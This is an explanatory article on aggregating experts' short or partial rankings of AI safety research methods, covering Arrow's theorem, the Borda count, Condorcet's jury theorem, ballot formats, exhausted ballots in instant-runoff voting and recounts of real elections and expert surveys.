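# Combining experts' short rankings of AI safety research methods

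## Why experts are asked to rank safety methods, and the basic terms of vote counting

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals their developers never intended. Its methods include interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does, and scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. In adversarial training, another method, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. Nobody has the money or staff to pursue every method fully, so funders and laboratories ask experts which ones look most promising. The experts usually name or rank only a handful.

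Combining these partial answers into one result is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions from their members' views. The theory goes back to eighteenth-century French work on voting, and most of its terms still come from elections.

### Decisions that call for a ranking

Decision-makers need different things from the experts depending on the decision. A funder with a fixed budget needs a set of proposals worth funding, and the order within the set hardly matters. A research lead with one free team needs a single winner. A laboratory that plans to test several methods in turn needs a ranking, since the budget may run out before the later tests begin.

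The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with public, corporate and philanthropic partners. The project funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In its February 2026 announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Institute reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen. On its page *The Alignment Project*, the Institute describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

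For the opening stage, the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each applicant up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. Eight hundred entries of that length come to nearly a million words, and the timetable left one week between the deadline and the first decisions. A reviewer who wanted to rank all the entries would have had to read them all in that week.

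The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, a set of answers to applicants, gives the fullest account of how the Institute planned to use its reviewers' opinions. Research sponsors, the experts who would later help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, reviewed the first-stage entries. Each entry had to pass five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. When an applicant asked which criterion was usually decisive, the Institute replied that it judged entries holistically. It set no quota for the shortlist. A separate panel then assessed the full applications and made recommendations to a selection board, which made the decisions. Sponsors did not sit on that panel, because the Institute did not want them to advocate for proposals they had helped to shape. Individual funders could also apply their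 own scoring methods.

The published procedure includes the order of the stages and the criteria, but no rule for combining several reviewers' differing opinions of one proposal into a verdict, or for choosing between two proposals that both pass every criterion. The panel may well have settled both by discussion, as many grant panels do.

Other programmes divide the work among more people. In another of its grant programmes, the UK AI Security Institute received over 300 applications, and more than 150 external reviewers cut them to 82. An expert panel then assessed those on merit and potential impact, and the Institute picked the final 20. With that many reviewers, each presumably read only a few proposals. Such a reviewer can say which of the proposals she read was best, but can't judge how they compare with the rest.

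### Why the choice rests on judgement

A funder would have little need of expert opinion if it could measure which safety method works best. Measurement can answer some questions. For example, a developer can count how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of test inputs before and after adversarial training. Interpretability has no comparable count because it produces an understanding of the model, and the value of that understanding depends on what people later do with it.

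In *TASTE*, a benchmark of researchers' choices between safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give two more reasons why progress is hard to verify. Work on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, which nobody can test yet. Work on detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is itself an unsolved research problem. They also point out that a poor initial choice of direction can waste a lot of time and money, though even the experienced researchers in their study often disagreed about which proposals were good.

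Experiments still matter, since experts form their opinions partly by reading about them. But a result on current models may not hold for more capable ones, as the UK AI Security Institute warns in announcing its grants, so someone has to judge how far it applies.

### Candidates, ballots and rules

Suppose five experts rank interpretability (A), scalable oversight (B) and adversarial training (C) from best to worst. Two rank them A, B, C; two rank them C, B, A; and one ranks them B, A, C.

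| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A safety method, research area or proposal that experts compare | A, B and C |
| Ballot | One expert's answer | "B, A, C" |
| Full ranking | A ballot that orders every candidate | "C, B, A" |
| Short ballot | A ballot on which an expert ranks or names only a few of the candidates | An expert writes "A" and stops |
| Aggregation rule | A procedure that turns a set of ballots into a winner, a set of winners or one ranking | "Most first places wins" produces a tie between A and C |
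| Majority | More than half of the experts | Three of the five place A above C |
| Pairwise winner | A candidate that beats every other in head-to-head majority comparison | B beats A by 3 to 2 and beats C by 3 to 2 |

The pairwise winner is also called the Condorcet winner, after the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet, who advocated head-to-head voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a slightly broader definition, which also includes a candidate that ties with some of the others.

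Scalable oversight is the pairwise winner in this example, although only one of the five experts ranks it first, which puts it last in a count of first places. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and moves its ballots to their next choice, would eliminate it immediately and elect interpretability. Because the same rankings produce different winners under different rules, a report that "experts favour interpretability" would reflect the counting rule as well as the experts' opinions.

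### Arrow's theorem

Sometimes there is no pairwise winner. Suppose three experts rank interpretability (A), scalable oversight (B) and adversarial training (C). The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each expert's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. If the panel compared two methods and then matched the winner against the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order of comparisons would determine the result.

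In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow listed properties that any reasonable voting rule should have and asked which rules have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the now-standard version, which has five conditions.

- The rule can handle any combination of rankings that the experts might submit.
- It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
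- If every expert places one candidate above another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no single expert whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's order of two candidates depends only on how the experts order those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two candidates no rule satisfies all five requirements. The cycle shows that head-to-head majority voting does not always produce a ranking. Other rules avoid cycles but break other requirements. The Borda count gives points by position on each ballot and adds them up, so it always yields a ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, with points running from four for first place to one for last. One voter has the order A, B, C, D and the other two have B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B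 falls to 9 points and A wins with 10. The group's ranking of A and B has reversed, even though each voter still prefers the same one of the two.

This also gives A's supporter a reason to lie. When critics raised this objection, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people.

The theorem shows that no rule using only rankings can have all five properties for every possible set of expert opinions. Every procedure gives up something, so a funder cannot defend a result just by saying that a neutral procedure produced it. The choice of what to give up also needs a defence. The theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad or that every result is arbitrary. If all the experts agree, for example, any sensible rule will reflect that.

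One way around this problem works when opinions follow a regular pattern. Suppose the experts can line the methods up on a single scale, such as how soon each might pay off, and each expert likes a method less the further it lies from her favourite point. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, head-to-head majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. It is doubtful that safety experts fit this pattern, because they disagree about which dangers matter most and which methods are tractable as well as about timing, and one scale may not capture all these differences.

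Another solution is for reviewers to grade each method on a common scale from "excellent" to "terrible". If the group then orders the methods by their median grade, the conditions, suitably adapted, all hold. The pass marks in the Alignment Project are very coarse grades. But "good" may mean different things to different reviewers, and a coarse scale leaves many proposals tied, which is awkward when 101 shortlisted proposals compete for 60 grants.

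### What a ballot stands for

Arrow's conditions don't specify what the experts' rankings are for. A ballot can be read as a preference, in which case a good rule gives fair weight to each expert's preference, or as a noisy estimate of which method will work, in which case a good rule identifies that method as often as possible. These two goals tend to lead to different rules.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two candidates that accepts any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and responds in the right direction when a voter switches. This is an argument of the preference kind, because it doesn't depend on the voters being right about anything.

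When there are several grants to award, simple majority voting can be unfair to the preferences of a minority. Suppose nine experts advise on three grants. Six of them rank every interpretability proposal above every oversight proposal, and the other three do the opposite. If the experts vote on the grants one at a time, interpretability proposals win all three. If every expert has an equal claim on the outcome, that is hard to defend, and the obvious division is two grants for interpretability and one for oversight. This is the argument for proportional outcomes, in which a group of voters gets a share of the winners that matches its share of the ballots.

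If the ballots are read as estimates, the three dissenters are not entitled to a share of the grants. Their ballots are evidence that oversight may work, which the funder weighs against the evidence on the other side, and all three grants may go to interpretability. The funder might still spread the money, because it is unsure who is right and because a third project in one area often adds less than the first in another. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance for the Alignment Project has a similar aim, to widen the range of ideas that researchers bring to the problem. But the spread depends on the chances of success and the returns to further money, so it need not match the size of the camps, and a cheap project with only one backer could be worth funding.

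The estimate reading seems to fit most grant decisions better. Reviewers advise on how to spend someone else's money, and it is not clear why their preferences should count apart from what they know. The preference reading is more plausible when a research community divides up its own time, or when experts disagree about values, such as which harms to address first. Real disagreements probably involve both estimates and preferences, and a ballot does not separate them.

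The classic argument for trusting a majority's estimate is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose experts vote on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a technology is safe. If each expert is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one expert, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each expert is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, about 75 per cent in a group of eleven and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

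Both assumptions can fail. Eleven experts who are each right only 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 25 per cent of the time, so adding members makes a badly informed panel worse. Independence is doubtful in a small field whose members read the same papers and often trained in the same few places. If they all repeat one person's opinion, a hundred ballots carry no more information than one.

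If ballots are estimates, there is good reason to use every position on them. In the example with five experts, scalable oversight had fewer first places than either of its rivals, but no expert ranked it last, while two ranked interpretability last and three ranked adversarial training last. A rule that ignores the lower places discards this evidence, so treating ballots as estimates favours rules that use the whole ballot, such as point totals, head-to-head comparisons or statistical models. It also allows a funder to give more weight to experts with better records, which May's requirement of equal treatment forbids.

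The lower places in a ranking are evidence only if the expert knows something about the methods in them. An interpretability researcher who must rank twenty methods may have an informed opinion about four and order the other sixteen by reputation or guesswork. Her full ranking may then reflect no more knowledge than a ballot listing only those four.

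## What a short ballot records and what it leaves out

When an interpretability researcher has an informed opinion on four methods out of twenty, the survey designer chooses how she reports it. Four formats are common. In a ranked top-k list, she lists her k favourite methods in order, so a top-3 list might be "oversight, evaluations, interpretability". In an unordered pick of k, she chooses k methods without ordering them. In a rating of a subset, she uses a fixed scale, such as one to five, to rate the methods she feels able to judge and skips the others. In a pairwise choice, she sees two methods at a time and chooses the better one.

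Only grades show how highly an expert thinks of a candidate. A researcher who considers all twenty methods hopeless can still rank one first, and her ranking won't distinguish it from a method she thinks highly of. But grades produce ties. An expert who grades 27 candidates on a five-point scale ties at least 60 of the 351 possible pairs, even if she spreads her grades as evenly as she can. Orders derived from grades also tend to contain more errors. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, each with 10 to 25 items. Converting workers' numerical answers into comparisons often gave noisier data than asking for comparisons directly.

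Pairwise choices are precise but slow. A list of 105 candidates contains 5,460 pairs, and at ten seconds each an expert would need fifteen hours to judge them all. She could skip the pairs whose order follows from her earlier answers, but ranking all 105 would still take at least 559 choices in the worst case. A pairwise survey therefore has to show each expert a small sample of the pairs, so most of her ranking stays unknown here too.

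### How many comparisons a short list settles

A full ranking of n candidates settles the order of every pair, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A ranked list of k candidates settles the k(k − 1)/2 pairs within the list. If the expert considers every candidate she left out worse than every one she listed, it also settles k(n − k) pairs that have one candidate on the list and one off it. The total is

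k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k).

An ordered top-3 list from 105 candidates settles 3 pairs within the list and 306 between listed and unlisted candidates. That is 309 of the 5,460 pairs, or less than 6 per cent. The expert would have to rank 31 candidates to settle half of them. An unordered pick of k from n candidates settles only the k(n − k) pairs between picked and unpicked candidates, so a pick of 3 from 24 settles 63 of 276 pairs. Asking for the order of the three would add only three more pairs, but a funder with a single grant to award would need them to choose among the three.

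The larger term in the formula depends on the assumption that experts consider omitted candidates worse than listed ones. If experts may omit candidates for other reasons, we can safely infer preferences only between pairs of listed candidates.

| Ballot | All pairs | Settled if every omitted candidate is worse | Settled if an omission means nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked top 3 of 10 | 45 | 24 | 3 |
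| Ranked top 3 of 105 | 5,460 | 309 | 3 |
| Unordered 3 of 24 | 276 | 63 | 0 |
| Unordered 10 of 27 | 351 | 170 | 0 |

### One set of opinions at different ballot lengths

In an invented example, thirty experts compare five methods: interpretability (A); scalable oversight (B); adversarial training (C); dangerous-capability evaluations (D), which test whether a model could help with things like cyberattacks or weapons; and training-data filtering (E), which removes hazardous material from the text a model learns from. Each expert has a complete ranking in mind, but the ballot length, the largest number of methods an expert may rank, limits how much of that ranking the ballot can record.

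| Experts | Full ranking, best to worst | Ballot length 3 | Ballot length 2 | Ballot length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A D E B C | A D E | A D | A |
| 8 | B D C E A | B D C | B D | B |
| 4 | C B D E A | C B D | C B | C |
| 3 | C D B E A | C D B | C D | C |
| 4 | D E C B A | D E C | D E | D |
| 1 | E B C D A | E B C | E B | E |

If omitted candidates rank below the listed ones, a ballot over five candidates settles four of the ten pairs at length 1, seven at length 2 and nine at length 3. The share of settled pairs would rise more slowly with more candidates.

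The organisers could then ignore the order on each ballot and count how many experts named each method.

| Ballot length | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 29 | 15 |

Interpretability leads when each expert names one method and comes last when each names three, although the experts' opinions are the same in both cases. Dangerous-capability evaluations move from fourth place to first because 21 experts rank them second.

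Twenty experts rank interpretability last and the others rank it first, but none of the shortened ballots shows that anyone ranked it last. At length 3, each of the twenty leaves out interpretability and one other method, which for fifteen of them is data filtering. If the organisers compare two methods using only the ballots that list at least one of them, interpretability beats data filtering by 10 to 5. On the full rankings, data filtering wins by 20 to 10.

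### How two expert surveys asked the question

In the largest recent survey of this type, experts picked items without ranking them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, a Delphi study led by the research group MIT FutureTech. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The researchers recruited 272 experts and ran three rounds in late 2025. In one question, they asked which three of 24 areas of AI risk the experts were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years".

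Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts. Power centralisation followed with 23.5 per cent, then disinformation and influence with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, meaning the breakdown of a shared picture of the facts, each had 21.6 per cent. If the experts had ticked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent, so the top five attracted real agreement, but their order is much less certain.

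The percentages correspond to whole numbers of people if 213 experts answered, one fewer than the number who completed all three rounds. That would mean 57 experts chose the first risk and 46 the fifth. If the 213 were a random sample of experts, the 95 per cent sampling interval would be 21.3 to 33.1 per cent for the first risk and 16.6 to 27.6 per cent for the fifth. The intervals overlap by more than half their width. This doesn't prove a tie, because the same people answered about both risks, but chance could easily produce a gap of eleven people unless most of those who chose one risk also chose the other. The true uncertainty is larger because the researchers found their experts through invitations, referrals and a public sign-up form rather than at random.

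MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks risks, not safety methods. One of its 24 risks is a lack of transparency or interpretability, which its website defines as the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions. An expert could rank that risk first and still expect little from interpretability research, and another could think evaluations would help with half the risks on the list. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is.

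The survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* comes closer to methods. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to judge 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models might take, and 76 completed the survey. Many are governance measures, such as whistleblower protection and external audits. Others are technical, including adversarial training, filtering training data and "unlearning", which removes a specific harmful capability from a model.

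The experts first rated each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful bias. For each of the 108 pairs of measure and risk, they chose one of five grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know" or "not feasible". They then selected the 10 measures that they thought would together reduce systemic risk most, without ranking them.

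Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits before deployment on their ten-place ballots. Uuk and colleagues listed the measures by how often experts selected them and called the list a ranking, although no expert had ranked the measures. They named eight measures as priorities, partly because more than 40 per cent of the experts had selected each one. That is a low threshold, because the average measure would appear on 37 per cent of the ballots if every expert filled all ten places.

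The ratings and the combinations sometimes gave different results. A ban on high-stakes applications did better in the combinations than in the ratings, while access for vetted outside researchers did worse. Uuk and colleagues suggest that some measures may add less once others are in place, but they also warn that people could answer a complex survey inconsistently, which could produce such differences.

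### What a blank can mean

An expert may leave a method off her ballot for at least four reasons, only one of which fits the assumption behind the larger term in the formula.

| Meaning of the blank | What happened | Evidence against the method |
|---|---|---|
| Judged worse | She considered the method and prefers everything on her list | Yes |
| Judged equal | She thinks it as good as a method on her list, but had no place left | None, compared with that method |
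| Not understood | She saw the name but can't judge the method | None |
| Not read | She never got as far as that line | None |

The wording of the question makes some reasons for leaving a method off a short ballot more likely than others. Uuk and colleagues asked for a combination of ten measures, which gave experts a reason to avoid duplicates. Their list contained both third-party audits of models and outside assessment of a developer's own testing. An expert who thought the two did similar work might have picked one and used the other place for something different, though the measure she dropped may be better than half of those she kept. A question about which method should get the next grant could also lead an expert to leave out the method she thinks best, if it already has plenty of money.

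A survey's wording can also separate ignorance from disapproval. In the rating part of their survey, Uuk and colleagues told experts to answer "I don't know" for measures they were unfamiliar with. The instructions for choosing ten measures gave no such option, so a measure left unchosen could be either unfamiliar to the expert or poor in the expert's view.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of risks only in areas where they had relevant knowledge, so a blank meant that the subject was outside the expert's field. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. When asked for their three greatest concerns, however, experts could choose any risk. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 on that question but twentieth for severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have found risks outside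 their own fields especially salient, or may have given weight to harms that the severity scale does not capture well. Only three of the five leading concerns were also among the five risks rated most severe. The severity ratings did not clearly separate the top five risks either, since their averages all fell between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

The order of the items affects what people read. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a test on an online labour market in which raters chose one of six randomly ordered phrases to describe their experience. If every rater had read all six and picked the best fit, each position would have received about a sixth of the answers. The top position received 25.2 per cent, and the others between 13.9 and 17.3 per cent. Perhaps a tenth of the raters ticked the first phrase without reading, or perhaps many read down the list and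 stopped at the first phrase that roughly fitted. The test could not distinguish these explanations.

A similar thing happened with a list of faults that people could tick after audio and video calls. *On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys* (2018) reports that when researchers replaced the list's fixed order with a random one, the response rate for the item that had been at the top fell by more than 20 per cent. The proportion of people who ticked anything hardly changed, so the order mainly affected which faults they reported.

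Neither group consisted of experts choosing research methods, and people who care about the outcome may read more carefully. But a list of safety methods can be far longer than six phrases, and experts are more likely to stop reading before the end of a longer list. Random order spreads the resulting neglect over all the methods, so it doesn't fall unfairly on those near the bottom, but it doesn't show which methods an expert left unranked because they hadn't read them.

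Letting experts stop early has a less predictable effect. If every expert must fill three places, someone with two informed opinions will add a third method based on its reputation, and nobody counting the ballots can tell that guess from the other two choices. Voters for Australia's federal lower house must number every candidate, and *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) mentions the "donkey vote", in which some of them number the candidates from the top of the paper to the bottom. An expert who may stop early can leave her guess off the ballot, but the empty place could mean that she knew nothing about the remaining methods or that she thought none of them worth listing.

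Voters who are allowed to rank only some of the candidates often seem to do so. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) includes election data in which many people ranked only their top few candidates and very few ranked them all. In the Delphi study, the main article describes experts choosing three risks, but according to a supplementary file they could choose "up to three". The percentages alone do not show how many chose only one or two.

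A survey can reduce the confusion with little extra effort by asking each expert to mark the methods she feels able to judge before she ranks any. If she leaves a method unmarked, she did not read it or did not understand it. If she marks a method but does not rank it, she probably thought it no better than those on her list, but the organisers still would not know whether she thought it worse or equal.

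### The case for short ballots

Organisers who use short ballots could defend them with three premises.

1. Experts know their favourite methods better than the rest, so the missing places would have added little knowledge.
2. The missing places rarely change the result.
3. What is missing is missing at random, so the answers that experts gave are a fair guide to those they did not give.

The missing places may or may not change the result, depending on the counting rule. Whether they are missing at random depends largely on who answers and what the list contains. The premise about favourites is that experts find long rankings a burden and that the lower places they give are unreliable.

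Long rankings are plausibly a burden on experts, but the burden is hard to measure. Saeri and colleagues asked for only three concerns because, they say, ranking 24 risks takes a lot of mental effort and produces noisy answers towards the bottom. The six experts who piloted the survey also found it artificial to rank beyond the top few, but the researchers did not collect full rankings for comparison. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 29 experts, more than a quarter of those who started, did not finish. The researchers list the survey's length and difficulty among the likely reasons for the low response, along with the August holidays and the seniority of many of those they invited. Their survey asked for ratings and written reasons, though, so its dropout rate is weak evidence of how many experts would abandon a long ranking.

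The most direct evidence that lower places are less reliable comes from a survey of academics. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers chose between pairs of publication venues and an algorithm inferred each person's overall ranking. Choices that contradicted the person's own ranking tended to involve lower venues. On a scale where higher numbers mean better ranks, the better venue in these inconsistent pairs had an average position of 0.51, compared with 0.6 in a simulation with random answers.

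This supports the premise in a weak form. Only 3.3 per cent of all choices were inconsistent, and 55.7 per cent of the respondents had no inconsistencies. The study also gives a range of 1.6 to 3.2 per cent across fields, which cannot be right if the overall figure is 3.3, but the rate is small either way. The true rate of error could be higher, because the algorithm fitted each ranking to the same choices that the study then checked against it. Even so, academics seem to have fairly stable opinions about venues well below their favourites. If experts on AI safety resemble them, a ballot that stops after three places leaves out many usable opinions.

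Some evidence points the other way. *Choosing to Rank* also compares two ways of predicting complete rankings of types of sushi. One predicts a person's favourite, then the next favourite, and so on. The other starts with the type the person likes least and works up. The last few places, predicted from the bottom, were slightly easier to get right than the first few, predicted from the top. This may only mean that people agree more about what they dislike than about what they like, which is little evidence of how sure each person is. Also, most people who rank sushi have eaten it, whereas few experts have worked with every safety method on a list.

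The Delphi study gives weak evidence of the same pattern among AI experts. It asked how vulnerable each of seven groups, from developers to the general public, is to each risk. The experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the cases that they typically rated "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14 per cent of those rated "moderately vulnerable". When they rated sectors of the economy, agreement was strong at both the top and the bottom of the scale. This is partly a result of the scale, because a median at either end requires at least half of the experts to choose that grade. The experts had also seen each other's answers. Still, the results suggest that experts may know least about the items in the middle of a ranking, whereas the premise about favourites implies that they know least about those at the bottom.

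A more basic problem with the premise is that it treats liking a method and knowing it as nearly the same thing. They often go together, since people tend to work on what they think will succeed. But a researcher who gave up on adversarial training after five years knows a great deal about a method she would now rank near the bottom. A top-3 ballot omits her best-informed opinion and may instead record her views on two or three methods she knows mostly from other people's papers.

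Organisers could let experts record low opinions on a short ballot by asking for the three best and the three worst of 24 methods, with no order within either group. If the experts consider the unnamed methods to lie in between, each ballot orders 117 of the 276 pairs, compared with 63 if it names only the three best. The blanks in the middle remain as ambiguous as before. Some experts may also hesitate to name a colleague's method as one of the worst, so the organisers would probably need to keep the answers anonymous.

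## Instant-runoff voting: elimination, transfer and exhausted ballots

When voters can rank only a few candidates, some ballots run out of names before the count ends, and expert surveys with short rankings have the same problem. Minneapolis lets voters rank three candidates and New York City five, and both use instant-runoff voting. Researchers have recounted many such elections with shorter ballots, so instant-runoff voting provides the best evidence on the claim that shortening rankings rarely changes the result.

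The count goes as follows.

1. Count each ballot for the candidate in its first place.
2. If one candidate has more than half of the ballots still counting, it wins.
3. Otherwise, remove the candidate with the fewest ballots.
4. Move each of that candidate's ballots to the next name on it that is still in the race. A ballot with no such name is exhausted and drops out of every later round.
5. Return to step 2 with the new totals.

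Stopping at step 2 doesn't change the winner, because a candidate with more than half of the live ballots has more than all its rivals combined and will still lead however ballots transfer among them.

Step 3 needs a rule for breaking ties. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, allow any method, such as a coin toss, and note that ties are unlikely in large elections. In a panel of thirty they are quite likely, so the organisers should choose the method before they see the ballots.

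### Counting the thirty ballots

The table shows the count when the thirty experts introduced earlier may rank two methods and when they may rank three or more. The experts hold the same opinions in both cases about interpretability (A), scalable oversight (B), adversarial training (C), dangerous-capability evaluations (D) and training-data filtering (E).

| Ballot length | Round | A | B | C | D | E | Exhausted | Result |
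|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | E goes out |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | – | 0 | D goes out |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 7 | – | – | 4 | C goes out |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 13 | – | – | – | 7 | B wins |
| 3 or more | 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | E goes out |
| 3 or more | 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | – | 0 | D goes out |
| 3 or more | 3 | 10 | 9 | 11 | – | – | 0 | B goes out |
| 3 or more | 4 | 10 | – | 20 | – | – | 0 | C wins |

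At ballot length 1, no votes can transfer, and interpretability wins with ten first places. With the same expert opinions, the winner is therefore interpretability, scalable oversight or adversarial training, depending on how many methods the form lets experts rank. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which win under the Borda count and in head-to-head comparison, are eliminated in the second round every time because only four experts put them first.

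Once D is eliminated, the four experts who ranked it first determine which method goes out next. Their second choice, E, has already been eliminated. If experts may list only two methods, these four ballots are exhausted, and C stays at seven votes and is eliminated next. If they may list three, the four ballots transfer to C, which moves from last place to first, and B is eliminated instead.

That means two experts can change the winner by changing their third choices. Suppose that at ballot length 3, two of these four experts rank B third instead of C. When D is eliminated, B rises to 11 votes and C only to 9. C is then eliminated, and B beats A by 18 to 10, with two ballots exhausted.

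If only one of them makes the change, A, B and C each have ten ballots, and a tie-break decides which is removed. If B is removed, C beats A by 19 to 10. If C is removed, B beats A by 17 to 10. If A is removed, B and C are still tied, because the ten experts who favour A listed only D and E after it. The organisers would be choosing between B and C by lot.

### A majority of which ballots?

At ballot length 2, scalable oversight wins with 13 of the 23 ballots still in the count, or 57 per cent. Those 13 are only 43 per cent of the 30 ballots the experts cast, so it would be false to report that "a majority of experts chose scalable oversight".

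Public elections produce the same gap. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (McCune and Naber, 2026) illustrates it with Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives. Voters cast 188,571 ballots, so a majority of all ballots was 94,286. Mary Peltola beat Sarah Palin by 91,265 votes to 86,044 without reaching that majority, because 11,262 people had ranked only Nick Begich, who was eliminated first.

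McCune and Naber also summarise the objections to exhaustion that the political scientists Burnett and Kogan raised in 2015. The winner may lack the majority that the rule is supposed to guarantee, complete ballots might have elected someone else, and voters whose ballots expire lose their say in the final round. The last objection is about fairness to voters. For a funder who treats the ballots as estimates of what will work, the problem is lost information, because the final comparison leaves out people who may know a lot about both remaining methods.

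Peltola would probably have won in Alaska even with complete ballots, unless the people who ranked only Begich differed a good deal from his other supporters. Palin would have needed about 73 per cent of those 11,262 people to win, and she received 64 per cent of the Begich supporters who did name a second choice.

New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor was closer. The table of rounds reprinted in *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) shows Eric Adams beating Kathryn Garcia by 404,513 to 397,316, with 140,202 ballots exhausted. Maya Wiley was the last candidate eliminated. Of her 254,728 votes, 130,384 went to Garcia, 49,856 to Adams, and 74,488 were exhausted. If those exhausted ballots had split in the same proportions as the ones that transferred, Garcia would have gained about 33,000 votes on Adams and won. That is a strong assumption, since voters who left both finalists off a five-place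 ballot may not have cared which of them won.

Such contests seem to be unusual. *Simpler Than You Think* examines 110 elections held in New York, Alaska and Portland in 2021 and 2024, and fills in the exhausted ballots using several models of voters' preferences. In 107 of the elections, completing the ballots was very unlikely to change the outcome.

Exhausted ballots can change which method is eliminated in an earlier round, so comparing their number with the final margin can miss their effect. In the thirty-expert example, complete ballots elect C. At ballot length 2, C is eliminated because four ballots expire in the third round, and B beats A in the final round. All seven experts whose ballots expired prefer B to A, so an organiser who asked them to choose between the two finalists would see B's lead grow to 20 against 10, and might wrongly conclude that the blanks had made no difference.

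### How often the ballot length matters

Tomlinson and colleagues studied this question with proofs, simulations and records of 168 elections from PrefLib, a public library of voting data. The elections had between 3 and 29 candidates and included city contests in San Francisco and Glasgow, presidential elections of the American Psychological Association and 87 votes inside unnamed organisations.

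The researchers cut every ballot to each length shorter than the election had allowed and recounted the votes. For example, they cut a ballot ranking five candidates to its first four choices, then its first three, and so on. Different lengths produced two different winners in 41 elections and three in one election, so ballot length could change the winner in 25 per cent of the elections. The share was 14 per cent where the original ballots had at most five places and 35 per cent where they had more, no doubt partly because long ballots can be cut in more ways.

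They also tested how much the results depended on who voted. From each election they drew ballots at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until they had as many as in the original. This repeats some ballots and omits others, as if a slightly different group from the same population had voted. Over 10,000 repetitions, the most extreme case had six different winners across the ballot lengths, but the average stayed between one and two for every election.

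One of the elections was the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. Bob Kiss won the real count, but Kurt Wright had the most first places and would have won at ballot length 1. At length 2, Kiss and Wright won the redrawn elections about equally often. Todd and Volić (2026) add in *BallotRank* that Andy Montroll lost even though he beat every other candidate head to head. The same happens to dangerous-capability evaluations in the thirty-expert example.

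#### How bad it can get

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, with k candidates and fixed voter preferences, changing the ballot length can produce up to k − 1 different winners. The limit is k − 1 because a ballot with k − 1 places omits only each voter's last choice, so it always elects the same winner as a full ranking.

Leaving aside elections decided by a tie-break, producing k − 1 different winners from k candidates takes at least nine voters when k is three and at least 2k² − 2k when k is larger. Five safety methods would need at least 40 experts to produce four different winners, so thirty experts can produce at most three, as they do in the example. With 24 methods, 23 different winners would take at least 1,104 experts. Small panels therefore avoid the worst case, but even two different winners can mislead a funder.

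A second theorem shows that almost any sequence of winners is possible as ballot length increases. For instance, one candidate could win at every odd length and another at every even length. The only restriction is that a candidate who would be eliminated in round h or earlier under full rankings cannot win at ballot length h or more.

A ballot that ranks h methods cannot be exhausted until h methods have been eliminated. Top-3 ballots therefore produce the same totals as full rankings in the first three rounds and eliminate the same three methods. With five methods, only the final round could differ, but with 24 methods, the last 20 of 23 rounds could. If the organisers publish the reversed order of elimination as a ranking of the methods, only the three lowest places are certain to match those from full rankings.

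#### Larger sets of elections

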